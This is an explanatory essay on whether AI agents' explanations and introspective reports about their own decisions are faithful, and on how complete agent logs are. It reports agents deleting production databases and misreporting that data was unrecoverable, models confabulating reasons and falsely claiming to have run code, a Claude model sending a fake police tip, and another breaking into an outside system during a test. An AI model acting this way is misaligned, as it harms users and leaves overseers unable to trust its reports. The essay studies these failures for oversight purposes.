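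Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them. The gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. This means that the explanations removed about 27% of the predictor's errors. The same gain produces a higher NSG when there were fewer errors to remove, so a rise from 90% to 98% would give an NSG of 0.8. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

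Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. NSG, averaged over five predictors, was positive for every model and ranged from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28% and GPT-5.2 scored 35%. Larger models did no better beyond a modest size.

These explanations clearly contain information that helps a predictor, but any sensible explanation might help, even without information available only to the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude models, NSG was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's.

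The advantage that Mayne and colleagues emphasize was consistent but small. Most of the predictive value came from reasons an outsider could have supplied, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was around 7% for the leading models.

The clearest case is a version of the trolley problem in which a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men, contrary to its stated principle. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had little reason to doubt it.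 Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly inconsistent on the same question.

Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of any subject, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on moral dilemmas was −30%, so a predictor would have done better to ignore its explanations.

NSG measures something close to the most valuable information in the engineer's interview, the conditions under which she would have acted differently. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. A faithful explanation would include the fact that the decision was close, but Mayne and colleagues never saw a model mention this.

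In the same study, the Qwen 3 models' explanations were more useful for prediction than their reasoning traces, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. This can be consistent with Young's finding that traces mention hints more often than answers do, because a trace may contain more of what influenced the model, along with other material that makes those influences harder to find. Teams should therefore keep both the explanations and the traces.

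The evidence above concerns single yes-or-no decisions about a few listed features. An agent on call makes dozens of decisions in a row, and each depends on the results of the last. Some evidence suggests that explanations get worse under such conditions. *TriEx* (2026) checked the explanations of poker-playing agents against the odds and what the agents then did. Once there were shared cards on the table and a longer history of bets, far more explanations contradicted the facts or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision.

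*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In their test, Mayne and colleagues told the model from the start that it had to explain itself. An agent that restarts a database at night usually has no such instruction, so its decisions may differ from those it would make with one.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

Interviewers who use the critical decision method ask what-if questions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues put a similar question to models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). A model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative movie review. It then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own classification would change. The researchers gave it the edited text to see whether the classification changed. This design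 is attractive because anyone can check the model's answer.

The ten models came from two older families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. This might be because larger models are better writers, not because they know themselves better. A good writer can turn a positive review into a negative one without knowing how a particular reader decides.

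When the model had to identify the key reasons for its classification before editing those parts of the text, its edits more closely matched the passages that human annotators considered important, but they changed its own classification less often. Asking for reasons had made the model's explanation look more human but less faithful to its actual decision. Keeping the original classification and the request for an edit in one conversation gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 comparisons, which is a modest argument for questioning an agent before its session closes.

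### Training for more faithful explanations

Developers might be able to train models to explain themselves better. This is harder than training a model to solve math problems, because there is no fixed answer key. A word that changes one model's decision may have no effect on another's.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, published in July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained models to give explanations that mention what changed their answers. They start with a question, such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and then insert a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. If the model's answer changes, for example from "to be helpful" to "to take credit," its explanation should mention the word, and if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model is rewarded for explanations that meet this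 standard, which makes it more likely to produce them. In another version, the researchers insert a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer.

The researchers scored each model by the correlation between whether an insertion changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on datasets that the model hadn't trained on.

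Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but they often still wrote in their explanations that the word had made no difference. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, at least in these models.

The improvement carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to another. A Llama model trained on random words reached only 0.178 on biased hints, and the other combinations did not show even that effect. This is a serious weakness for operations work, where the influences are backups, timeouts and half-finished deployments, and nobody can list them all in advance. The experiments also involved only two models, both small. Before training, the researchers worked out which insertions mattered, but they did not recheck this as the models changed. They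 caution that part of the gain may therefore come from shifts in the models' decisions. The method is promising, but an operations team could not yet rely on it.

### AI and human accounts compared

People's explanations are unreliable too, so the fair comparison is with an engineer in an interview.

The agent remembers its work better than the engineer does while its session is open. The session normally holds every query the agent ran and every result it received, word for word, whereas the engineer will soon forget most of six quiet minutes. Once the session closes, anyone with the log has the same information as the model. The engineer also remembers things that no log contains, such as a colleague's remark at lunch that the backups have been running late.

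Pressure to please can distort explanations from both people and AI systems. An engineer may hide a shortcut from her manager to protect her job. Models tend to go along with whoever is asking, because developers train them partly on what people approve of. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of a small software company, PocketOS, and then produced a confession that Live Science quoted in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*. That sentence admits fault but doesn't explain what led the agent to delete the database. After an agent from the company Replit deleted a user's database in 2025, the user pressed it hard and even asked it for a groveling letter of apology, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*. An explanation produced under such pressure probably reflects what the user wanted to hear.

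A team can reopen copies of an agent's session and ask the same question a hundred times in different words, and no answer will affect the next. This is rarely possible with a human witness. An engineer who is questioned again remembers what she said last time, so a consistent story from her proves little.

The answers may vary for bad reasons, though. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool did nothing, but its description promised to clear "processing strain." After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. The models were reporting states, not reasons for actions, but the results show how much the surrounding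 wording can affect what a model reports about itself. Even a hundred matching answers wouldn't show that an explanation is correct, since a model can give the same wrong reason every time.

The greatest advantage of a human account is that the engineer's colleagues have done the same job on other nights and can contradict her. A second copy of the agent can't fill that role, because it has the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. A different company's model is more independent, but not completely, as the answers of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to the trolley question showed. The surest way to test an agent's account is to check it against the facts. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how the Replit agent told its user that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered everything.

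### Asking about the six minutes

In the database example, it would be a mistake to ask the next morning, "Why did you wait six minutes before the restart?", because the question assumes that the agent chose to wait. If the harness imposed the delay, the model would find a gap in the record and a backup running at the time, and would very likely give the backup as the reason. A human engineer would remember that the software had made her wait. It would be better to ask before the session closes and to start with what happened between the alert and the restart, as the critical decision method does.

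The team should also read the reasoning trace. If the backup appears in the trace before the wait began, the agent had the information in time, although it may not have acted on it. If the backup doesn't appear, that is very weak evidence that the agent didn't know about it, because models often leave out what they learned from a tool.

The team can also ask whether the agent would have waited on a busy afternoon. The answer might help them predict its behavior, but they should treat it as a guess to test. The agent can't tell them that the person who schedules the backups often starts them late, unless somebody wrote that down where the agent could read it.

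## Whether a model can observe its own internal states

When a team asks the agent why it waited, the agent might infer an answer from the text of the session, as an outsider could. It might also draw on its activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. This is possible in principle because later steps of the computation can use activations from earlier in the session. The team could learn something that isn't in the record only if the answer draws on these activations.

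Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behavior. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own "temperature," a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Other researchers gave the same prompt and sentence to a different model, which inferred the temperature just as well, so the first model's correct report did not show self-knowledge.

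In this research, introspection means reporting an internal state by accessing it rather than inferring it from outward behavior. Testing for it is difficult because nobody knows what a correct description of a model's internal state would be.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, from 2025. The experiment has four steps:

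1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust," and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a pattern that represents dust.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its network, and asks whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question, the researcher adds the dust pattern to its activations at one layer, meaning one stage of the computation. The text stays the same.
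4. Another model grades the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, say that there is an injected thought, and name the right concept. It must also report the injection before it mentions the concept.

The last requirement matters because a model can learn about the injection by reading its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

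Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. The explanation in step 2, which on-call agents aren't given, helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

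Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the state is correct.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so it would change if the state were different. A model that calls itself a language model may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the model, not through text that the model has already written.
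- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model say "love," and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word. The answer is correct, but the model has recognized nothing about itself.

Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that the fourth criterion is met. That evidence comes from the yes-or-no question, since an urge to say "dust" would not by itself make the model answer "yes."

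Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent whether it meant to wait. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it then made up a reason why bread had come to mind. So the model apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was intentional, but its explanation was false.

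### The anomaly-detection objection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel examined two kinds of test and argued that experiments like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense.

In one kind of experiment, researchers compute labels from a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples, and ask it to label new ones. The models that Singh and colleagues tested probably did this by guessing from the text rather than by reading their own activations. Simple classifiers that had access only to the input words matched or beat the models. When the labels were based on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common label.

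Concept injection avoids this problem because the text doesn't change. But "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly, which makes the situation unusual without anyone altering the activations directly.

Four open-weight models often mistook the suggestive prompt for an injection. Gemma 3 27B did so 48.5% of the time but detected only 10.9% of real injections. Adding "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer didn't solve the problem. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time.

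Singh and colleagues imagine a very simple detector of this kind, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be right nearly every time, but it wouldn't involve the model examining its own thoughts.

They don't conclude that models can't introspect. They had no access to the model Lindsey tested, and they acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from. But their result does mean that passing the original test is weak evidence of introspection.

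*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) had already reported a related weakness. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people have a real signal that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. An incident team would find such a report hard to use, because the agent would be right that something had affected it but wrong about the cause.

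### How the reports arise

Several groups have since looked for the mechanism inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced it in Gemma 3 27B. By default, one group of internal features pushes the model to answer "no." An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this group, allowing the model to answer "yes." Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's result.

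The same paper found that the ability appears when developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and is absent before that. Other parts of training seem to hide it. When the researchers removed the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model almost always denied an earlier injection, even though its middle layers carried clear signs of it. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. A low score in one experiment may therefore understate what a model can report.

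*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by injecting a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asking the model which one. Three models located it 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, but the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. Different components of the network influenced whether the model reported a change and which position it gave.

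Zou and colleagues also answer the anomaly-detection objection. They consider detecting an anomaly inside oneself a form of introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as its own, while Zou and colleagues accept Lindsey's more functional criteria. An operations team doesn't need to settle this question, because an anomaly detector gives it the same information whether or not the detection counts as introspection.

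### Masked introspection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, published in August, reported a much more negative result. He altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether anything had changed. His framework compares the answers with three baselines:

- sham runs in which he altered nothing
- random disturbances that do a similar amount of damage
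- an outside observer, a copy of the model that sees only the visible output

The outside observer is included to catch reports like the one in the temperature example, which contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer. This check hardly mattered, because the models failed the easiest comparison. Given one altered run and one sham run, their answers would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, which is no better than chance.

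The activations did contain the information, though. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations from outside, detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara trained for the task classified all 200 test runs correctly. One model without this training always gave the same answer, but it tended to state lower confidence after an alteration. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. His models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out the ability that Lindsey found in Claude.

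*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap for injected "pain" states in November. The states changed what the model did, and researchers could read them from its activations, but the model's reports of them barely exceeded those in matched control runs. This is discouraging for incident reviews, which are mostly concerned with states that change behavior.

Another November paper, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), compared probes of a model's internal states with the model's own reports during training. The researchers disturbed the model's internal processing of one of nine sentences, and the model had to say which one. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time while the model was guessing. By the end of the base model's training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score dropped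 to 37.7% when the researchers made the disturbance at a later layer.

A high score on this task may not mean much, because reporting the location of the disturbed sentence requires little insight into the rest of the computation. The location is evidently easy to extract, since a probe could find it better than chance even in an untrained network with random weights. Rubin and colleagues warn that success on the task may not extend to explaining a model's reasoning.

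### Training models to introspect

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the first of the experiments that come closest to asking a model for a reason. In *Self-Interpretability*, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. They randomly assigned each character weights for five features, so Macbeth might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The training data contained example choices but not the weights.

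In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is a perfect match. For versions without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 for characters not used in those examples. The models also reported more accurately on preferences they already had.

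Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but the training may have separately taught the model to favor high ceilings and to describe itself as favoring them. The model's report would then be accurate without depending on what happens when the model chooses. Morris and Plunkett named this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

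*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model's reports about its internal states can be accurate without depending on those states. The researchers trained models to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron at a particular word. The reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, so the models must have been relying on something else that usually correlated with it. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of this. However, the skill didn't carry over to neurons or layers outside the training, and reporting a neuron's activation is much simpler than reporting the reason for a decision.

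Researchers may eventually be able to check a self-report without knowing the right answer. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) again trained models to choose for fictitious characters. In models that reported their preferences faithfully, the internal computations for choosing and reporting were more similar than in models that did not.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) is the closest of these projects to operations work. It adds an "observer" role to a model, with the same weights and access to the same activations, and trains it to answer questions about the model's behavior. In one example, the observer identified that Qwen3.6-27B had falsely claimed to have run some code. It could also answer a question about how the model would behave if the prompt were different. An investigator could use the observer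 on a saved transcript to ask what the model did or would do, but the answers would not necessarily explain why.

### Reporting a reason for the wait

None of these experiments tested whether an agent can report why it took a particular step in a long task, such as waiting before a restart. Plunkett and colleagues came closest, but they asked about stable preferences that applied to every choice of a certain type. A six-minute wait is a single decision that may depend on a status line the agent read a moment earlier.

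The results on concept injection may also transfer badly, because the mechanism that researchers have found responds to activations that don't fit the context. An injected concept such as dust is out of place in a conversation about something else, but a running backup is an ordinary thing for an on-call agent to be processing. If the backup caused the wait, there may have been no anomaly to detect. Safety-II is mostly about ordinary influences like this one.

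A proper test would start with a decision whose cause researchers had established. They would change the model's internal representation of the backup without changing the text, confirm that the agent no longer waited, and check whether its explanation changed too. They would also give the same transcript to a different model, because if that model explained the wait equally well, the agent's account would add nothing.

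Models seem to have some advantage in predicting their own behavior. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models could. Mayne and colleagues found a similar but small advantage when they tested models' self-explanations. A model could get this advantage by working out what it would do, without observing how it decides. For now, a team should give the agent's reason for waiting only slightly more weight than the opinion of a colleague who has read the same log.

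## What an agent's logs record and what they leave out

If an agent's own account of a decision adds little to what a colleague could work out from the log, then it matters a great deal what the log contains. Software writes the log during the work, so unlike an explanation, it doesn't rely on memory. Airlines have used recorded data to study routine flights for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how much one can learn from such records.

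### One trace, line by line

The on-call agent in the database example might have left this trace:

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14:05 | Instruction | The alert, with the runbook: restart the database |
| 2:14:09 | Reasoning text | Check the database's condition before restarting |
| 2:14:10 | Tool call and arguments | Get status; database: orders |
| 2:14:40 | Result | Error: no reply after 30 seconds |
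| 2:14:41 | Retry | The same call again |
| 2:14:43 | Result | Forty lines of status, including "backup running" |
| 2:20:44 | Tool call and arguments | Restart; database: orders |
| 2:20:44 | Approval | An automatic rule allowed the restart |
| 2:20:58 | Result | Restart complete |

The instruction, here a one-line runbook, describes work-as-imagined, which is how people expect the work to be done. The reasoning text may leave out what drove the decision. The arguments of a tool call are details the model fills in, such as which database to restart. The retry, in which a second attempt worked after something failed, is a small adjustment that is easy to overlook.

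The log has no entries between 2:14:43 and 2:20:44. A language model is either producing text or not running, so to wait on purpose, the agent would have to call a timer, run other queries, or end its turn and rely on the harness to start it again. A complete log would record any of these. If this log is complete, the model probably didn't choose to wait, and something around it was slow or imposed a delay. If the log is incomplete, a missing entry may explain the wait.

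Many logs are incomplete. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that companies use to record what their software does, has conventions for AI agents. In 2025, these covered model and tool names, timing, errors and the amount of text processed. Recording the text itself and the arguments and results of tool calls was optional because this content may be sensitive. A team that kept the defaults would have most of the times in the table but little of the right-hand column.

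In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally gave customers summaries of their newer models' reasoning instead of the full text. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can save the full text.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools also record some events poorly or not at all, including retries, approvals, handoffs from one agent to another, and fallbacks, in which the software tries a second method after the first fails.

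### Measuring how complete a log is

Nian and colleagues propose ways to measure these gaps for audits, where someone has to establish what an agent did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. The measures work equally well when nothing went wrong.

Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs. To measure record fidelity, the analyst lists the fields needed to reconstruct each logged action's effect, calculates the share of those fields that the log contains, and averages the shares across all logged actions.

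Suppose the agent takes ten relevant actions in a night, and reconstructing each one requires six fields: the tool, the time, the arguments, the result, who requested the action and who approved it. The log has entries for nine of the actions, and each entry contains three of the six fields.

Action coverage = 9 / 10 = 0.9

Record fidelity = 3 / 6 = 0.5

The unlogged action doesn't lower record fidelity, because the average includes only logged actions. Across all actions, the log contains 27 of the 60 fields, or 45%. A manager who hears that the company logs 90% of its agent's actions would probably think the log is more complete than it is.

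Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as a blocked attempt, an approval or a retry, that a reader can identify from the log. A companion measure, gap burden, is the total time or number of steps in the missing phases. It is useful because one missing phase could be a single step or a thousand.

In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but leaves out that a rule blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent changed the text, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor would want these missing details to help determine whether the agent was trying to get around the rule, while a Safety-II researcher would want them to see how the agent adjusted.

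None of these measures would detect the six-minute gap. Nian and colleagues treat a run as a sequence of steps and a phase as a group of consecutive steps. A delay in which nothing happens is not a step, so a log could score perfectly and still contain an unexplained gap. They also acknowledge that lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the software failed to record. The software may need to mark where each phase begins and ends.

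### One missing field

Suppose the company requires a person to approve every restart. If the log contains only the word "approved," with no field identifying the approver, nobody can tell from it whether the agent complied. Collecting more logs in the same format wouldn't help.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. Checking an agent's log against a rule has three possible verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide. If a rule requires a certain set of fields, and one of them is missing from every entry that could supply it, the verdict is always the third. The proof takes only a few lines, because a decision requires all the fields and one is absent. They admit that the result isn't deep, but its consequences are serious, because no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace in the surviving material.

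Record fidelity doesn't reveal this problem. In the example above, the score is 0.5 whether the same three fields are missing from all nine entries or different ones are missing from each. The team can't check any restart if the approver is missing throughout, but it can check some if the gaps are scattered.

The wait is also hard to explain from the trace, which gives one time for the restart call, 2:20:44. That could be when the model requested the restart or when the harness carried it out. Unless the log contains both times, the team may be unable to tell whether the model waited or the harness delayed the request. A second timestamp could show which, but someone would have had to add it beforehand.

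Having to choose a log's fields in advance is less of a problem for auditors, who know which rules they will check and can list the fields they need. Safety-II researchers are looking for things the designers didn't imagine. Whoever chooses the fields relies on work-as-imagined, which is their idea of how the work is done. The log is therefore likely to be weakest where the actual work differs from that idea, which is a good argument for saving everything.

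### What a complete log still omits

An agent receives only what its harness passes to it, so a full log contains every cue from the situation that the agent could have noticed. Researchers have never had such a record for a person. If Hoffman's weather forecaster had been logged this way, the record would have included her view of the downtown buildings.

But the log doesn't show which cues mattered. The line about the backup looks the same whether the agent acted on it or ignored it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that logs list events in chronological order, which hides what each step relied on. Neighboring steps may be unrelated, and a step may use a result from much earlier. Their software links two steps when a later tool call contains something from an earlier result, such as a file name. It records weaker matches, such as shared search terms, separately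 as candidate links.

This approach suits data analysis, in which one step passes a file or a number to the next. It would probably miss the reason for the wait before the restart. The restart call contains only the database's name, which was already in the alert, so the software would have no firm basis for linking the restart to the backup. An action's arguments usually don't show why the agent delayed it. Wu and colleagues also have little data yet on how accurate their links are, because they have labeled only ten traces by hand.

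A reader can easily fill the gap with a guess. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from events that influenced it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. A good reason for an action may also have had no influence on it. A running backup would justify waiting, so anyone who reads this log will be tempted to conclude that the backup caused the wait. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly gave sensible reasons that had played no part in their choices.

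A log includes the options an agent rejected only if the agent wrote them down. If the log doesn't mention calling an engineer, a reader often can't tell whether the agent decided against it or never thought of it. The log also can't show what the agent would have done under other conditions, such as whether it would have waited on a busy afternoon.

Information about some conditions never reaches the software. Perhaps the company's largest customer was launching a product at three that morning and only the sales staff knew. The launch can't have been one of the agent's reasons for waiting, but anyone judging whether the wait was wise would need to know about it.

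The approval entry shows that a rule allowed the restart, but not who wrote the rule or whether that person had considered backups. Public documents about agents also give few details about how agents are controlled. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and other public sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

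The evidence is scattered further when several agents share the work. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task. The agents may even belong to different companies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organization's controls can reach. Successes can also arise from such interactions. If a storage company's agent ran the backup and asked the on-call agent for six more minutes, the database team's log would contain the request but not the reasons for it.

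### How airlines study routine flights

Airlines dealt with much of this long before AI agents existed. A modern airliner records hundreds of measurements during a flight, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. In flight data monitoring, the airline collects these recordings from routine flights, and software searches them for anything outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast. Nearly all of these flights land safely without passengers noticing a problem.

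The data show that the plane was fast but not why. An air traffic controller may have asked the crew to keep their speed up because another plane was close behind, or the crew may have misjudged the wind. To find out, many airlines use a go-between, often called a gatekeeper, who is usually a pilot the other pilots trust. The analysts don't see the crew's names, but the gatekeeper can look up who was flying, ask them what happened, and pass on the answer without identifying them. This makes it safer for pilots to be honest.

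Even then, the airline learns only about flights that crossed a limit. Some airlines also run line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and note what difficulties arose, what errors the crew made and how the crew handled them. KUNC's *air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) describes a US study group that went through thousands of normal flights that safety auditors had monitored over nearly a decade. Manual flying errors occurred on one in four of these flights, none of which would appear in a database of accidents.

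Flight data monitoring transfers well to AI agents, whose logs contain words as well as measurements. The gatekeeper's conversation with the crew transfers badly, because a model takes the crew's place and its explanations are unreliable. A team can still question the people around the agent, such as the engineer who wrote the approval rule. Cockpit observation also loses most of its value. An observer on a flight notices glances and gestures that the flight data don't include, but someone watching the on-call agent would mostly see what the log already records.

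Researchers have also studied what automation did in accidents, although they couldn't interview it. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, focusing on the automation in each. They traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and ended, and asked how the automation had helped as well as how it had hindered.

*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists several findings that apply to software operations. One automated system can hide another's misbehavior. When one system compensates for another, an aircraft can end up in an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. The retry at 2:14:41 could be a small case of this. If the status tool fails every night and the second attempt always works, every run counts as a success while the tool gets worse.

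Rayo and colleagues' work suggests that researchers can learn a lot about a machine's part in events without its own account. But accidents usually receive long investigations, and nobody will spend months investigating a six-minute wait. The flight crews were also central to resolving the automation's misbehavior, which they did by changing its configuration. When an agent handles an alert alone at night, no crew is there to reconfigure it or to report later what happened.

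### Cheap records and their costs

Despite these gaps, logs have advantages over interviews. The Dutch hospital researchers interviewed sixteen people about one task, whereas software can log every run, including the thousands that nobody would choose to discuss. There is also no interviewer to please or fear, and no run is singled out for observation, because the software logs them all in the same way.

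Good logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a program that intercepts each tool call and saves its arguments, result, time and approval decision. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a call, while a model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The program also links and signs the entries so that later changes can be detected. This matters if people will use the log to check the agent's account, and it has to happen from the start because signing a log later doesn't prove that nobody altered it earlier. Nian's group was testing its own program and hasn't yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system, but the delay is so short that it's unlikely to be the main obstacle to good logging.

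Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping complete logs. A tool that looks up a failed order may return a customer's name, address and payment history, and a complete log keeps a copy of all of it. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organizations to limit the personal data they hold. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and restricted access, but they haven't established which methods would leave the log good enough for an audit. Their result implies that if a company deletes all tool results to protect its customers, it can no longer answer any question that depends on what the agent read.

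Logs also capture the words of the employees who instruct the agent and approve its actions. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which keeping records for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. An engineer who knows her manager can search the log may phone a colleague instead of typing, so the log lacks part of the reason for what happened next.

Finally, somebody has to read the logs. One case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, looks like an example of what happens when nobody does. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing practice tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting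 forms. On July 18, it used a police form to send an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on October 7, more than eleven weeks later.

This is weaker evidence of an unread log than it seems, because the police objected to the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip. Anthropic may have taken weeks to find the transcript, or it may have found it sooner and taken time to investigate and notify the police. The police's own records are a clearer example of an unread log. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was in the website's records, marked as spam, and that the police found it there after Anthropic told them about it.

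Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic later scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the one from January. Staff discovered the omission in August, about seven months after the January transcript was recorded, while collecting transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models.

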